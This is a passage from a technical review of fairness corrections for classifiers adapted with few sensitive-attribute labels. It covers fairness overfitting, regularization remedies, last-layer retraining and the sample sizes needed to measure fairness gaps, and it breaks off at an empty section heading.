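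In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on Adult, COMPAS and a set of credit card records. The prompts contained 16 labelled examples, while fine-tuning used the full training sets of about 4,900 to 39,000 people. Fine-tuning was significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons. It also gave better predictions in most comparisons.

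This result favours changing the weights, but the two approaches used vastly different amounts of data, so we cannot tell whether fine-tuning on the same 16 people would have beaten putting them in the prompt. Fine-tuning alone was also not enough. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned without any fairness measure, had a true positive gap of 0.618 between racial groups on COMPAS. When Li and colleagues first altered the training data to reduce bias, the gap fell to between 0.051 and 0.156, depending on the method.

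Fine-tuned language models were not significantly better than conventional classifiers with conventional corrections in any of the 18 fairness comparisons. On COMPAS, equalized odds post-processing cut the conventional classifiers' average gap in true positive rate between racial groups from 0.236 to 0.022, while accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.5%.

Li and colleagues also found a reason why earlier studies of prompting got better results. Those studies often used test sets with equal numbers from each group and class. When Li and colleagues replaced such a set with a random sample of the data on Adult, the average parity gap more than doubled.

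## The case that fairness penalties overfit small samples

Any correction that changes a model's weights has to measure the fairness gap on the adaptation set. Sceptics object that a flexible network can close the gap for the people in that set without becoming fairer to anyone else. This is fairness overfitting, and it becomes more likely as the set shrinks.

Suppose a network accepts 15 of the 25 men in an adaptation set and 10 of the 25 women, a parity gap of 0.20. Gradient descent could close the gap by reducing the network's reliance on a proxy for sex, which would help other women too. But a large image network has more than enough weights to memorise five photographs, so gradient descent could also raise the scores of five particular women by using details that no other woman's photograph shares. Both solutions bring the penalty to zero, so the penalty does not favour the one that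 generalises.

### How a penalty switches itself off

Penalties that compare errors, such as those for equal opportunity and equalized odds, also stop working if the network memorises the adaptation set. Once it gives all fifty people a score near 0 or 1 that matches their true class, there is almost no error to compare. The gap g is then near zero, and so is the gradient of g², which is proportional to g. The cross-entropy loss can cause this memorisation on its own.

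*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested MinDiff on networks of many sizes, trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. MinDiff is a penalty in Google's TensorFlow toolkit that compares the score distributions of truly positive examples across groups. In networks too small to fit the training data perfectly, the penalty narrowed the gap in true positive rates on test data. It had almost no effect in larger networks because their training gap had already fallen to zero, which the paper calls an "illusion of fairness".

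Demographic parity is an exception, as Veldanda and colleagues point out. A perfect classifier can still have a parity gap, so memorising the labels does not reduce a parity penalty to zero. But a network can satisfy that penalty by memorising individual people, as in the example of the five women.

### Chest X-rays

The best-known evidence for the sceptics comes from Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a network to detect five conditions on chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it.

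They tried three penalties. The first is the absolute difference between the sexes' average losses ("equal loss"). The second is the equalized odds penalty that Mao and colleagues later used on the last layer. The third rewards a ratio of mean scores close to 1, which corresponds to demographic parity. They first computed each penalty on the training images. A network that fits those images looks fair on them even if it is unfair on other images, so they then computed the penalties on a holdout set. They also tried max-min training, which minimises the loss of whichever sex currently has the higher loss.

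The table gives the AUC gap between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

| Penalty and where it applied | Gap, training | Gap, holdout | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss, training data | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds, training data | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Parity ratio, training data | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss, holdout set | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
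| Equalized odds, holdout set | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Parity ratio, holdout set | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Max-min, training data | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

All three holdout corrections left a wider test gap than no correction. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting the penalty on the holdout set and to the penalties being poor proxies for the AUC gap.

The table supports the second reason better than the first. Fairness overfitting means a small gap on the data used for the correction and a larger one on new data. Here, the holdout corrections widened the gap even on the holdout set, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. There was also very little to correct, because the base model already ranked men and women almost equally well on the roughly 44,700 holdout images.

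The test set had only 234 images, so the last column is unreliable. If 30 men and 30 women had each condition and the model's true AUC were 0.8 for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.06. Most of the test gaps in the table are close to that.

Only the equal loss penalty on training data clearly narrowed the average test gap, and this result is fragile too. The gap shrank for three of the five conditions and grew for the other two. When Cherepanova and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, the average gap was 0.069, wider than with no penalty.

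### Face recognition

The face recognition experiments are better evidence of overfitting. The networks learned to match photographs of celebrities from CelebA, and the test set had 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training set. Without correction, a ResNet-152 matched 94.9% of the men's photographs and 90.7% of the women's.

These networks learn features that keep different people apart by a set margin. Cherepanova and colleagues roughly doubled the margin for women, from 0.35 to 0.75, to make the network distinguish them better. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people from the training set, but grew from 4.2 points to 8.1 on people the network had never seen. This is fairness overfitting, and the test set is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

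The equal loss penalty had a similar but milder effect. On a ResNet-18's training photographs, a small penalty turned a gap of 3.0 points in men's favour into one of 0.5 points in women's favour. On photographs of new people, the gap only fell from 4.6 to 4.3 points. Doubling the penalty cut training accuracy to about a third and left a test gap of 4.0 points.

For the holdout version, they set aside a tenth of the training photographs for the penalty. They write that fairness on test data got worse in every holdout experiment, but their appendix shows that the gap fell from 4.8 to 4.3 points with the smallest penalty. At twice that strength, it rose to 6.0.

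The networks in these experiments trained with the penalty over many passes, whereas few-shot adaptation makes a short correction to a finished model. The holdout sets were also larger, with thousands of images. This size difference strengthens the sceptics' case, since a network that can overfit a penalty on thousands of people should overfit one on fifty even more easily.

### Fairer by sex, less fair by age

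A correction can also make a classifier fairer on one attribute and less fair on another, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Among the five conditions, equal loss narrowed the sex gap most for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung), from 0.088 to 0.016. But Cherepanova and colleagues found that AUC differences between age groups grew for the same condition.

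One proposed explanation for the overfitting is the network's flexible decision boundary. Similar images lie close together in feature space, so moving the boundary to satisfy a constraint on sex can change the predictions for a cluster of people of similar age or skin tone. A linear model has less freedom to make such local changes.

The age result probably rests on a few dozen test images per group, but a check on faces supports the same conclusion. Cherepanova and colleagues took the network with the larger margin for women and hand-labelled the validation photographs on which it disagreed with the base model. Dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the photographs it newly got wrong and 3.8% of those it newly got right. On a separate collection with race labels, its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces, which the base model already recognised worst, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces.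 A firm that knows only the sex of its fifty people could not detect such a side effect.

### Measuring fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, give the problem a precise definition. For demographic parity, they measure the gap on a sample as

gap = |[sum of scores in group 0]/(n₀ + 2) − [sum of scores in group 1]/(n₁ + 2)|

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. Adding 2 avoids division by zero when a group is empty. The fairness generalization error is then

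E[gap on a new sample of the same size − gap on the training sample]

where E is the average over random samples and training runs. If the gap is 0.02 on the fifty people used for training and averages 0.10 on fresh sets of fifty, the error is 0.08. Because both terms use samples of the same size, noise that would exist without any training largely cancels out. A small error does not make a model fair, since a gap of 0.30 on both samples also gives an error of zero.

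Laakom and colleagues measured this error on COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute. For each sample size n, they drew 2n defendants, trained on half and tested on the rest, and repeated this 1,050 times with different draws and divisions. They compared ordinary training with three parity penalties. All four methods overfitted on fairness, most severely with the fewest samples. Some penalties slightly reduced the error, while others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training.

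The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than results from a single test set of 234 images. But each run trained a new network on the small sample, whereas a base model has already learned its task from far more people.

### What the bound depends on

Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. In its simplest form, it is

error ≤ √[(n/2) × E(B²) × I(W; V)], with B = 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

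I(W; V) is the mutual information between the trained weights W and the sample V of people's features and sensitive attributes. It measures how much the weights reveal about who was in the sample. It is high for a network that memorises its adaptation set and zero for a model fixed before anyone saw the data. The limit on how much the fairness gap can widen on new people rises as the model fits the sample more closely, and it is looser when one group is small.

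The factor B shows the effect of group size. B is 1/27 + 1/27 = 0.074 for 50 people split into 25 and 25, and 1/7 + 1/47 = 0.164 for a split of 5 and 45. With the same number of labels, the uneven split therefore gives a limit 2.2 times as high, almost entirely because of the group of five.

The mutual information term matters at least as much. If a developer uses the fifty people only to choose between two ready-made models, the choice can reveal at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, about the sample. With an even split, the limit is √(25 × 0.074² × 0.69) = 0.31. If the developer picks the best of 1,000 models, as in a search over random perturbations, the choice can reveal about ten bits and the limit rises to 0.97, which guarantees practically nothing. Gradient descent on millions of weights can reveal far more.

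Equalized odds is harder to guarantee. Its bound has the same form but replaces B with 2/(smallest count + 2), where the smallest count is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and true class. If that count is 12, the factor is 0.143, nearly twice the 0.074 for parity with an even split. If the fifty include no blond men, the factor is 1.

These limits describe the worst case, and actual overfitting may be much smaller. Laakom and colleagues derive tighter limits that use the model's losses instead of its weights. On COMPAS, the tighter limits were close to the measured error.

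*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) shows that a model can overfit people's features even when its weights reveal little about their groups, so a correction that uses the sensitive labels lightly is not necessarily safe. For a measured parity gap to generalize to the population, the model's dependence on the sample must grow more slowly than the sample size, and no group's share may shrink towards zero.

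### Training fewer weights

Most researchers who reply to the sceptics accept that overfitting happens and try to limit it. The simplest way to do this is to train fewer weights. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, the equalized odds gap widened much less on new people when they refitted only the last layer, on balanced data, than when they trained the whole network.

*FairTune* (2023) supports the same idea in medical imaging. It searches for which parts of a pretrained network to fine-tune and freezes the rest. This gave fairer results than standard fine-tuning on several data sets, and the best parts to tune depended on the task.

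But freezing layers may not be enough with fifty people. Mao and colleagues fitted 512 final weights to 6,276 images, so the last layer could not memorise them all. With fifty images and 512 features, a linear layer can usually match every label exactly, and an error-based penalty then stops having any effect, as it does in a large network. The number of trainable weights has to be small compared with the number of labelled people, which favours group thresholds or a strong penalty on the size of the weights.

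### Balancing the data

Laakom and colleagues suggest drawing half of every training batch from each group, because B is smallest when the groups are equal in size. The table shows the parity gap on COMPAS test data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. DiffDP penalises the difference in mean scores between the groups, HSIC penalises statistical dependence between predictions and gender, and Prejudice Remover penalises the information that predictions carry about gender.

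| Method | 250 people | 1,000 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP, balanced batches | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced batches | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Prejudice Remover, balanced batches | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.126 |

The order-of-magnitude improvement that Laakom and colleagues describe holds only for the first two methods with the largest samples. Balancing helped DiffDP least with the fewest labels, cutting its gap by 25% with 250 people, compared with nearly 90% with 2,500.

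A likely reason is that balanced batches add no new people. With 5 women and 45 men, each woman appears nine times as often as each man, which makes her easier to memorise. Balancing also leaves the group sizes in B unchanged, so the experiment does not directly test the bound. Labelling more women would reduce B by increasing their group size.

### Early stopping and stronger regularization

Another reply is to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO, which trains for the worst group, fails in large networks for the same reason as MinDiff: when the average training loss approaches zero, so does the worst group's loss. Adding early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on squared weights raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three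 tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with four kinds of regularization. Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Weight decay keeps the weights small. Smaller batches make the updates noisier. Flooding replaces the prediction loss L with

|L − b| + b

where b is a small positive number. If b is 0.1 and the loss is 0.3, training proceeds as usual. If the loss falls to 0.05, the sign of the gradient reverses and training pushes the loss back up. Some errors therefore remain, and the fairness penalty has something to act on.

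Early stopping produced the fairest models on Waterbirds, and flooding produced the fairest on CelebA. Weight decay also helped in large networks, but smaller batches helped only in medium-sized ones. With good regularization, the large networks became fairer than the small ones, so a fairness penalty can work even in a large network.

Cherepanova and colleagues also randomly swapped the identity labels of 30% of the men's photographs during training. The ResNet-18's accuracy gap on new people fell from 4.6 points to 3.0, and accuracy on women rose slightly. This fits the overfitting explanation, since the wrong labels may have acted as regularization. On X-rays, however, flipping labels had no consistent effect on the gap and made the predictions less accurate.

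Few-shot adaptation has early stopping built in, since a few small steps cannot move the weights far. Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data begins to rise, but holding out ten of fifty people would give a very noisy estimate of that loss. They may have to fix the number of steps beforehand, using experience from other data. Weight decay also needs to change, because it pulls weights towards zero, while a finished model should stay near its existing weights.

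### A loss with wider margins for small groups

*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a loss designed to make fairness carry over to new people. It builds on the observation that, in well-trained networks on CelebA, the gap between training and test data was more than ten times larger for equalized odds than for classification error.

Their loss requires the correct class's output to exceed every other class's by a set margin. The margin is larger for rarer classes, in proportion to 1/ñ^¼, where ñ is the class size adjusted for the sizes of its groups. A class with an ñ 16 times smaller gets twice the margin. The developer can add an extra amount for the smaller group within each class. These margins are meant to keep the decision boundary away from the few known members of a small group, so that new members, who will differ somewhat, also fall on the correct side.

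Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair under an equalized odds constraint. The table gives the constraint violation in per cent.

| Permitted violation | Ordinary loss, training | Ordinary loss, test | FIFA, training | FIFA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 20.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 26.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison is too favourable to FIFA. Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings by its test-set results, and FIFA has more settings to choose from. That may be why FIFA's fairness violation is smaller on test data than on training data in two of the three rows.

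Logistic regression, trained on the Adult data with the ordinary loss and a permitted fairness violation of 1%, had a violation of 6.8% in training and 6.7% on test data. This simple model, with tens of thousands of examples, barely overfitted, which agrees with the sceptics' view that flexibility causes the overfitting.

### The replies with only a handful of labels

Almost none of these replies has support from an experiment with a few dozen labels. Laakom and colleagues came closest with balanced batches for 250 people. Veldanda and colleagues used at least 4,795 labelled images in their regularization experiments, and Deng and colleagues used the full training sets. FIFA would be difficult to apply to fifty people because its margins depend on group sizes, and it can't calculate a margin for a group with no members in the sample.

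The meta-learning experiments applied fairness penalties using data from as few as five or ten people, in one or a few training steps. But those models had already learned from many related tasks, so the results do not show whether stopping early protects an ordinary base model from overfitting.

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, offer a remedy that suits data with few sensitive labels. It leaves the base model alone and trains a small module T, whose output it adds to the base model's:

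corrected output = base(x) + T(x)

Training the module minimises the average difference between the corrected and original outputs, plus λ times a fairness penalty. The penalty needs sensitive labels, but the first term needs neither class nor sensitive labels, so a firm with fifty labelled people could compute it on all its other photographs. If the module memorised five women by making large changes that also affected other people's outputs, the first term would increase. Unlike group thresholds, the module does not require a new person's sex as an input.

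Ţifrea and colleagues report that training a small module with a fairness penalty can work significantly better than training the whole model with the same penalty when sensitive labels are scarce. They also prove that, for simple models such as logistic regression, the two approaches have the same solution if they use the same data and penalty. The advantage must therefore come from the module's smaller size, the use of data from people without sensitive labels, or both. Neither adds information about the fairness gap, which the module still estimates from the few people with sensitive labels.

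## How many people must be labelled, and from which groups

The number of people whose group a developer must know depends heavily on whether the developer is using that data to reduce a fairness gap or to prove that the gap is gone.

### The error in a measured gap

Suppose a developer measures a true positive rate on n people who truly belong to the positive class ("positives" for short). If the real rate is p, the measurement has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. The gap between two groups combines the errors of both:

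SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

A classifier that accepts 80% of positives in both groups satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. If a developer labels ten positives in each group, the standard error of the measured gap in acceptance rates is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/10) = 0.18. For errors that follow a bell curve, the average size is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the measured gap averages 0.14 even though the true gap is zero. An exact count of the possible outcomes gives the same average and a 39% chance of measuring a gap of 0.20 or more.

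A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 490

positives in each group. If one person in five is a positive, the developer has to label about 2,500 people from each group to find them.

| Positives labelled per group | Standard error | 95% margin | Average gap shown by a fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
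| 10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 92 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 490 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 12,300 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Measuring demographic parity requires fewer labelled people, because it uses everyone in the sample, not only the positives. With acceptance rates near one half, a margin of error of 0.05 requires about 770 people per group.

Even the standard benchmarks fall short of these numbers. CelebA's test set has 2,480 blond women but only 180 blond men. If a network recognises about 80% of each group, the margin of error on the gap between them is six percentage points, so two methods whose gaps differ by three or four points may be equally fair.

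In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) repeatedly drew 50, 100 or 200 labelled people from each of four real data sets and compared the measured gap in true positive rates with the gap on the full test set. Many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fairly high share had the wrong sign. They also worked through an example in which one group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group are positives, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating that five-point gap to within one point takes at least 96,000 labelled people, because only 4% of them, fewer than 4,000, are positives from the smaller group.

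### Why small samples exaggerate unfairness

Sampling error pushes a measured gap up more often than down, since a gap counts as unfairness in either direction. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show this for several common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form: on average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. With two groups, this means that

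average of (measured gap)² = (true gap)² + SE²

The squared gap is also the fairness penalty from the section on fine-tuning. With ten positives per group, a perfectly fair model has an average measured squared gap of 0.032, about the same as a model with a real gap of 0.18 would have with unlimited data. Gradient descent reduces the penalty in the same way whether it comes from sampling noise or a real gap.

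Lum and colleagues remove the excess by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. If a developer measures a gap of 0.20 on ten positives per group, the corrected estimate is √(0.040 − 0.032), or about 0.09. The corrected square can be negative, which is best read as no evidence of a gap. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, adds more noise, so they subtract that too. On the Adult data, which includes some combinations of race and sex with fewer than 50 people, the differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not after the correction.

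### What a small group can prove

A developer may only want to know whether a gap exists. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of demographic parity that adapts to group size. It uses the normal approximation only if at least 30 people inside the group and 30 outside it receive each decision, which requires at least 120 people. Otherwise, it starts from a prior that treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible, updates it on the observed counts, and checks whether the resulting 95% interval for the gap contains zero.

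They use the test to work out how many refusals in a small group are enough to show discrimination. If the classifier refuses 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. At 50%, it needs nine. At 90%, the test cannot show that a group smaller than 35 is worse off, even if the classifier refuses every member. The chance of 35 refusals in a row is 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025, and a run of 34 is still too likely to happen by luck. The lack of a significant gap in a small group therefore does not show that the model treats the group fairly.

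Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, addresses the case most relevant here, in which a developer has plenty of examples but must label the sensitive attribute by hand. The paper builds its confidence intervals from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Unlike the bell-curve approximation, the inequality holds for samples of any size, but it gives wider intervals. In one example, a system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to is five percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. To claim with 95% confidence that this gap is real, a tester would need 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as the largest data set made for the purpose.

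That figure is too high for most systems because it assumes the largest possible variance, which a system could reach only by getting nearly every sentence wrong. With an error rate of 20%, the same formula gives about 2,460 sentences, and the bell-curve approximation gives about 980. Ethayarajh's check also suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary, since 95% intervals computed from as few as 100 examples contained the true gap every time.

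### Help from people without class labels

The model's scores can supply some of the missing information. The scores of a well-calibrated classifier are enough to estimate roughly how often it is right. Most classifiers are not calibrated, so Ji and colleagues use the labelled people to fit a curve for each group that turns scores into probabilities, then apply the curves to everybody else. The curves share a common prior, so data from larger groups also helps to fit the curve for a small one.

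With ten labelled people from the Adult data, the average error in measuring a neural network's accuracy gap between men and women fell from 19.7 percentage points to 5.1. With 200 labelled people, the error in the true positive gap fell from 16.3 points to 4.3. The intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew, probably because the curves were too simple.

Ji and colleagues assume that everyone's group is known and only the class labels are scarce, as in a hospital that knows every patient's sex but few diagnoses. The firm with the hair-colour network has plenty of class labels but few group labels, so it could use this method only by inferring people's groups, which would introduce the group classifier's errors.

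### Why a correction needs fewer labels than its verification

A gradient step needs a direction, and a few labelled people may be enough to show the direction of a gap even when they are too few to show its size. The bank in the first section accepts 90% of men who would repay and 60% of women who would. If it labelled ten from each group, men would have the higher acceptance rate in 92% of samples, the two rates would tie in 6%, and women would have the higher rate in fewer than 3%. A correction based on those twenty people would almost always be in the right direction. But the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 0.36, so the bank could not tell whether the gap was negligible or very large.

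The argument depends on a large gap between the groups. If the true rates were 80% and 75%, a sample of ten people from each group would show the correct group with the higher rate only half the time, and the wrong group 29% of the time. A few labels can therefore help reduce severe unfairness, but they are nearly useless for improving a model that is already close to fair.

One of Ethayarajh's examples shows the same thing with real data. It estimates how much more annotators disagreed about sentences from government documents than about other sentences. With a sample of 500, the 95% interval was 0 to 0.12, and the true difference was 0.029. The interval was just enough to show the direction of the difference, but its upper end was about four times the true value.

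A second reason applies to last-layer retraining, which refits the layer on group-balanced data without estimating a fairness gap. Every person in the set contributes to the fit, whichever group they belong to.

Checking that a correction helped is also easier than checking that the result is fair. The developer can run the old and new models on the same labelled people and count only those whose result changed. Suppose that, among 25 blond men whom neither model has seen, the new network corrects nine mistakes and makes one new one. If the correction made no overall difference to accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So 25 men can give decent evidence of an improvement, even though a sample that small gives the network's accuracy on blond men only to within about 16 percentage points.

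### From 92 blond men down to two

The best evidence on small adaptation sets comes from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They applied deep feature reweighting with a balanced set of 368 CelebA images, 92 from each of the four groups, then replaced increasing numbers of the blond men with blond women. The base model's worst-group accuracy was 44.1%. The table gives averages over three runs, and the numbers of men are approximate.

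| Blond men in the set | Worst-group accuracy after the refit | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 38% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 42% |
| 12 | 72.0% | 63% |
| 23 | 78.2% | 76% |
| 46 | 83.7% | 89% |
| 92 | 88.7% | 100% |

With 23 blond men, the refit achieved three quarters of the gain. LaBonte and colleagues report that the first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the gain on average across four benchmarks, but the four figures in their appendix average 56%. Neither average means much, because the benchmarks behaved differently. On MultiNLI, the full gain was less than one percentage point, and on Waterbirds, a quarter of the worst-group data produced only 7% of the gain.

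In this experiment, results on Waterbirds were unstable with fewer than ten images from each of the worst groups. With the fewest images, worst-group accuracy fell to 53.5%, well below the base model's 72.4%, so refitting on too few minority examples can be worse than leaving the model alone.

Two blond men helped on CelebA while several birds did not help on Waterbirds, and much of the difference comes from hair colour rather than sex. About 15% of CelebA's photographs show blond people, but every set in the table was half blond. Another experiment by LaBonte and colleagues separates the two effects. Worst-group accuracy was 41.9% when they refitted the last layer on the held-out images as they came, 73.7% with equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people, and 87.0% with all four groups equal. Balancing hair colour, which requires no sex labels, thus accounted for about 70% of the improvement.

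This helps the firm that knows the sex of fifty people. It has hair labels for all its photographs, so it can balance the classes and refit the last layer before it uses any of the fifty sex labels. However, this works only where the disadvantaged group is concentrated in a rare class. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, and there the same refit lowered worst-group accuracy from 69.2% to 64.7%.

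### Number or balance

Hill and colleagues investigated why last-layer retraining works even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training data. They first guessed that a network's features for its training images collapse towards the average of each class, while its features for new images stay spread out and so give the last layer more to learn from. They found little sign of this collapse during training of normal length.

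They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the size of each set fixed. The refit tended to raise worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and to lower it when the held-out set was less balanced. A refit at a given ratio was also close to a network trained entirely at that ratio. The correlation between the two averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it was weaker, ranging from 0.35 to 0.93, and each coefficient is based on only five ratios.

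Their explanation also covers why balancing by class works. In CelebA's training set, blond men make up 0.9% of all images but 5.7% of the blond ones, so a class-balanced set, which is half blond, contains nearly 3% blond men. LaBonte and colleagues reported a related result, which they called a "free lunch". Holding back 5% of the training data for a class-balanced refit raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 66.3% to 74.1% without any group labels. Hill and colleagues attribute much of this gain to a poor starting network, which had been trained with a form of class balancing that works badly on CelebA.

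Equal numbers from each group are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy declined as the groups approached equal size. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, two ways of selecting images for a CelebA refit gave worst-group accuracies of 83% and 84%, although blond men made up about 25% of the first selection and only 2% of the second. Balance alone does not explain this result, and which particular images a set contains seems to matter as well.

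Both studies held the total constant, so a larger share of blond men always meant a larger number of them. A developer can use the results to decide which groups to label, but not to determine whether 23 images from each group would work as well as 92. The smallest balanced sets in these experiments are larger than an adaptation set of fifty people.

The standard error formula gives the separate effects of the number of labelled people and the balance between groups on measurement. Suppose again that the classifier accepts 80% of positives in both groups.

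| Women labelled | Men labelled | Total | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 65 | 70 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 45 | 70 | 0.10 |

Labelling twenty more men barely improves the estimate, while labelling twenty more women nearly halves the error. A balanced set of fifty people gives a better estimate than an unbalanced set of seventy. A developer should therefore label more people from the smallest combination of group and class until it is as large as the others.

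A developer with an uneven set can discard people from the larger groups, draw the smaller groups more often, or give them more weight. Discarding wastes labels, since a set of 5 women and 45 men shrinks to ten people. But when Hill and colleagues balanced groups by repetition or weighting while training whole networks, worst-group accuracy collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments. Discarding also gave the best results for last-layer refits on CelebA. These sets had many more than five minority images, so the choice is less clear for very small sets.

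### Whom to label next

Finding members of a small group by random sampling can require checking many photographs. Even a firm that checks only photographs of people it already knows are blond would have to go through about 440 to find 25 men.

The base model can narrow the search further, because it fails most often on the people the firm is looking for. LaBonte and colleagues selected the held-out CelebA images that the network got most badly wrong, and blond men made up about 25% of them, compared with 1% of the whole held-out set. At that rate, the firm would find 25 blond men by checking about a hundred photographs.

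Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) can choose images before anyone has labelled them. The most successful version compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training and picks the images on which their predictions differ most. After those images are given class labels, it fine-tunes the last layer on them.

A small example shows why disagreement between models can reveal the minority groups. Suppose one model weights hair and make-up at 0.5 each, and another weights them at 0.8 and 0.2. For a blond woman with make-up, both clues equal 1, so each model's score is 1. For a blond man without make-up, the clues are 1 and −1, so the scores are 0 and 0.6. Moving weight from one clue to the other changes the score only when the clues conflict, which they do in the minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues prove a general version of this for a linear last layer, assuming both models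 use the same features.

SELF reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% on CelebA, ten points above class-balanced retraining and three below LaBonte and colleagues' version of deep feature reweighting. They say that SELF needs as few as 20 labels, but these are class labels, which most firms already have, and not labels of a sensitive attribute. They used 20, 100 or 500 images, whichever worked best on validation data, and larger sets generally gave better results. Images chosen at random also did fairly well, at 80.2%, although their results varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 0.9 for SELF).

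Choosing examples that the network gets wrong can also produce a bad training set. On CivilComments, fine-tuning on misclassified comments gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for random comments. The last layer could fit almost none of the misclassified comments, so they were probably too hard to learn without changing the features.

A developer can't measure the fairness gap on the same people used for the correction, however they were chosen. If they were all people the model had misclassified, for example, its measured error rate would be 100%. The developer needs to measure the gap on other people, chosen without regard to the model's decisions, but can still sample each combination of group and class separately.

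### Labels spent on choosing settings

A method's label count usually includes only the people used to fit the model's weights. Researchers usually compare fairness on a further set of people with known sensitive attributes to choose the step size, the strength of the fairness penalty and when to stop training.

SELF fits the last layer without group labels but uses them to choose its settings. LaBonte and colleagues tried 27 combinations of three set sizes, three step sizes and three early copies of the network. They chose among them by worst-group accuracy on half of the validation data, which for CelebA means about 9,900 images with known sex. SELF still worked well when they used only 1% of those labels for the choice. For CelebA, that left 99 images, which would include about one blond man if they were a random sample. One man is hardly enough to identify the best of 27 combinations,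 so the choice probably did not matter much.

When the choice does matter, a small validation set can be misleading. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true parity gap of 0.20, and measures each on the same 25 men and 25 women. Any one setting has about a 10% chance of showing a gap below 0.05. If the measurements were independent, the chance that at least one setting showed such a small gap would be nearly 90%. The true chance is lower because the measurements share the same 50 people. But the developer will still tend to pick a setting whose measured gap is too small by chance, and so report the classifier as fairer than it is.

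The simplest remedy is to fix the settings beforehand. In their version of deep feature reweighting, LaBonte and colleagues used one fixed penalty on large weights instead of searching for the best one. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.0%, compared with 89.4% for the original method, but it was slightly higher than the original's on two of the other three benchmarks. A developer with fifty labels would probably lose less by using standard settings than by setting aside twenty of those labels to find better ones.

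### Luck in the training run

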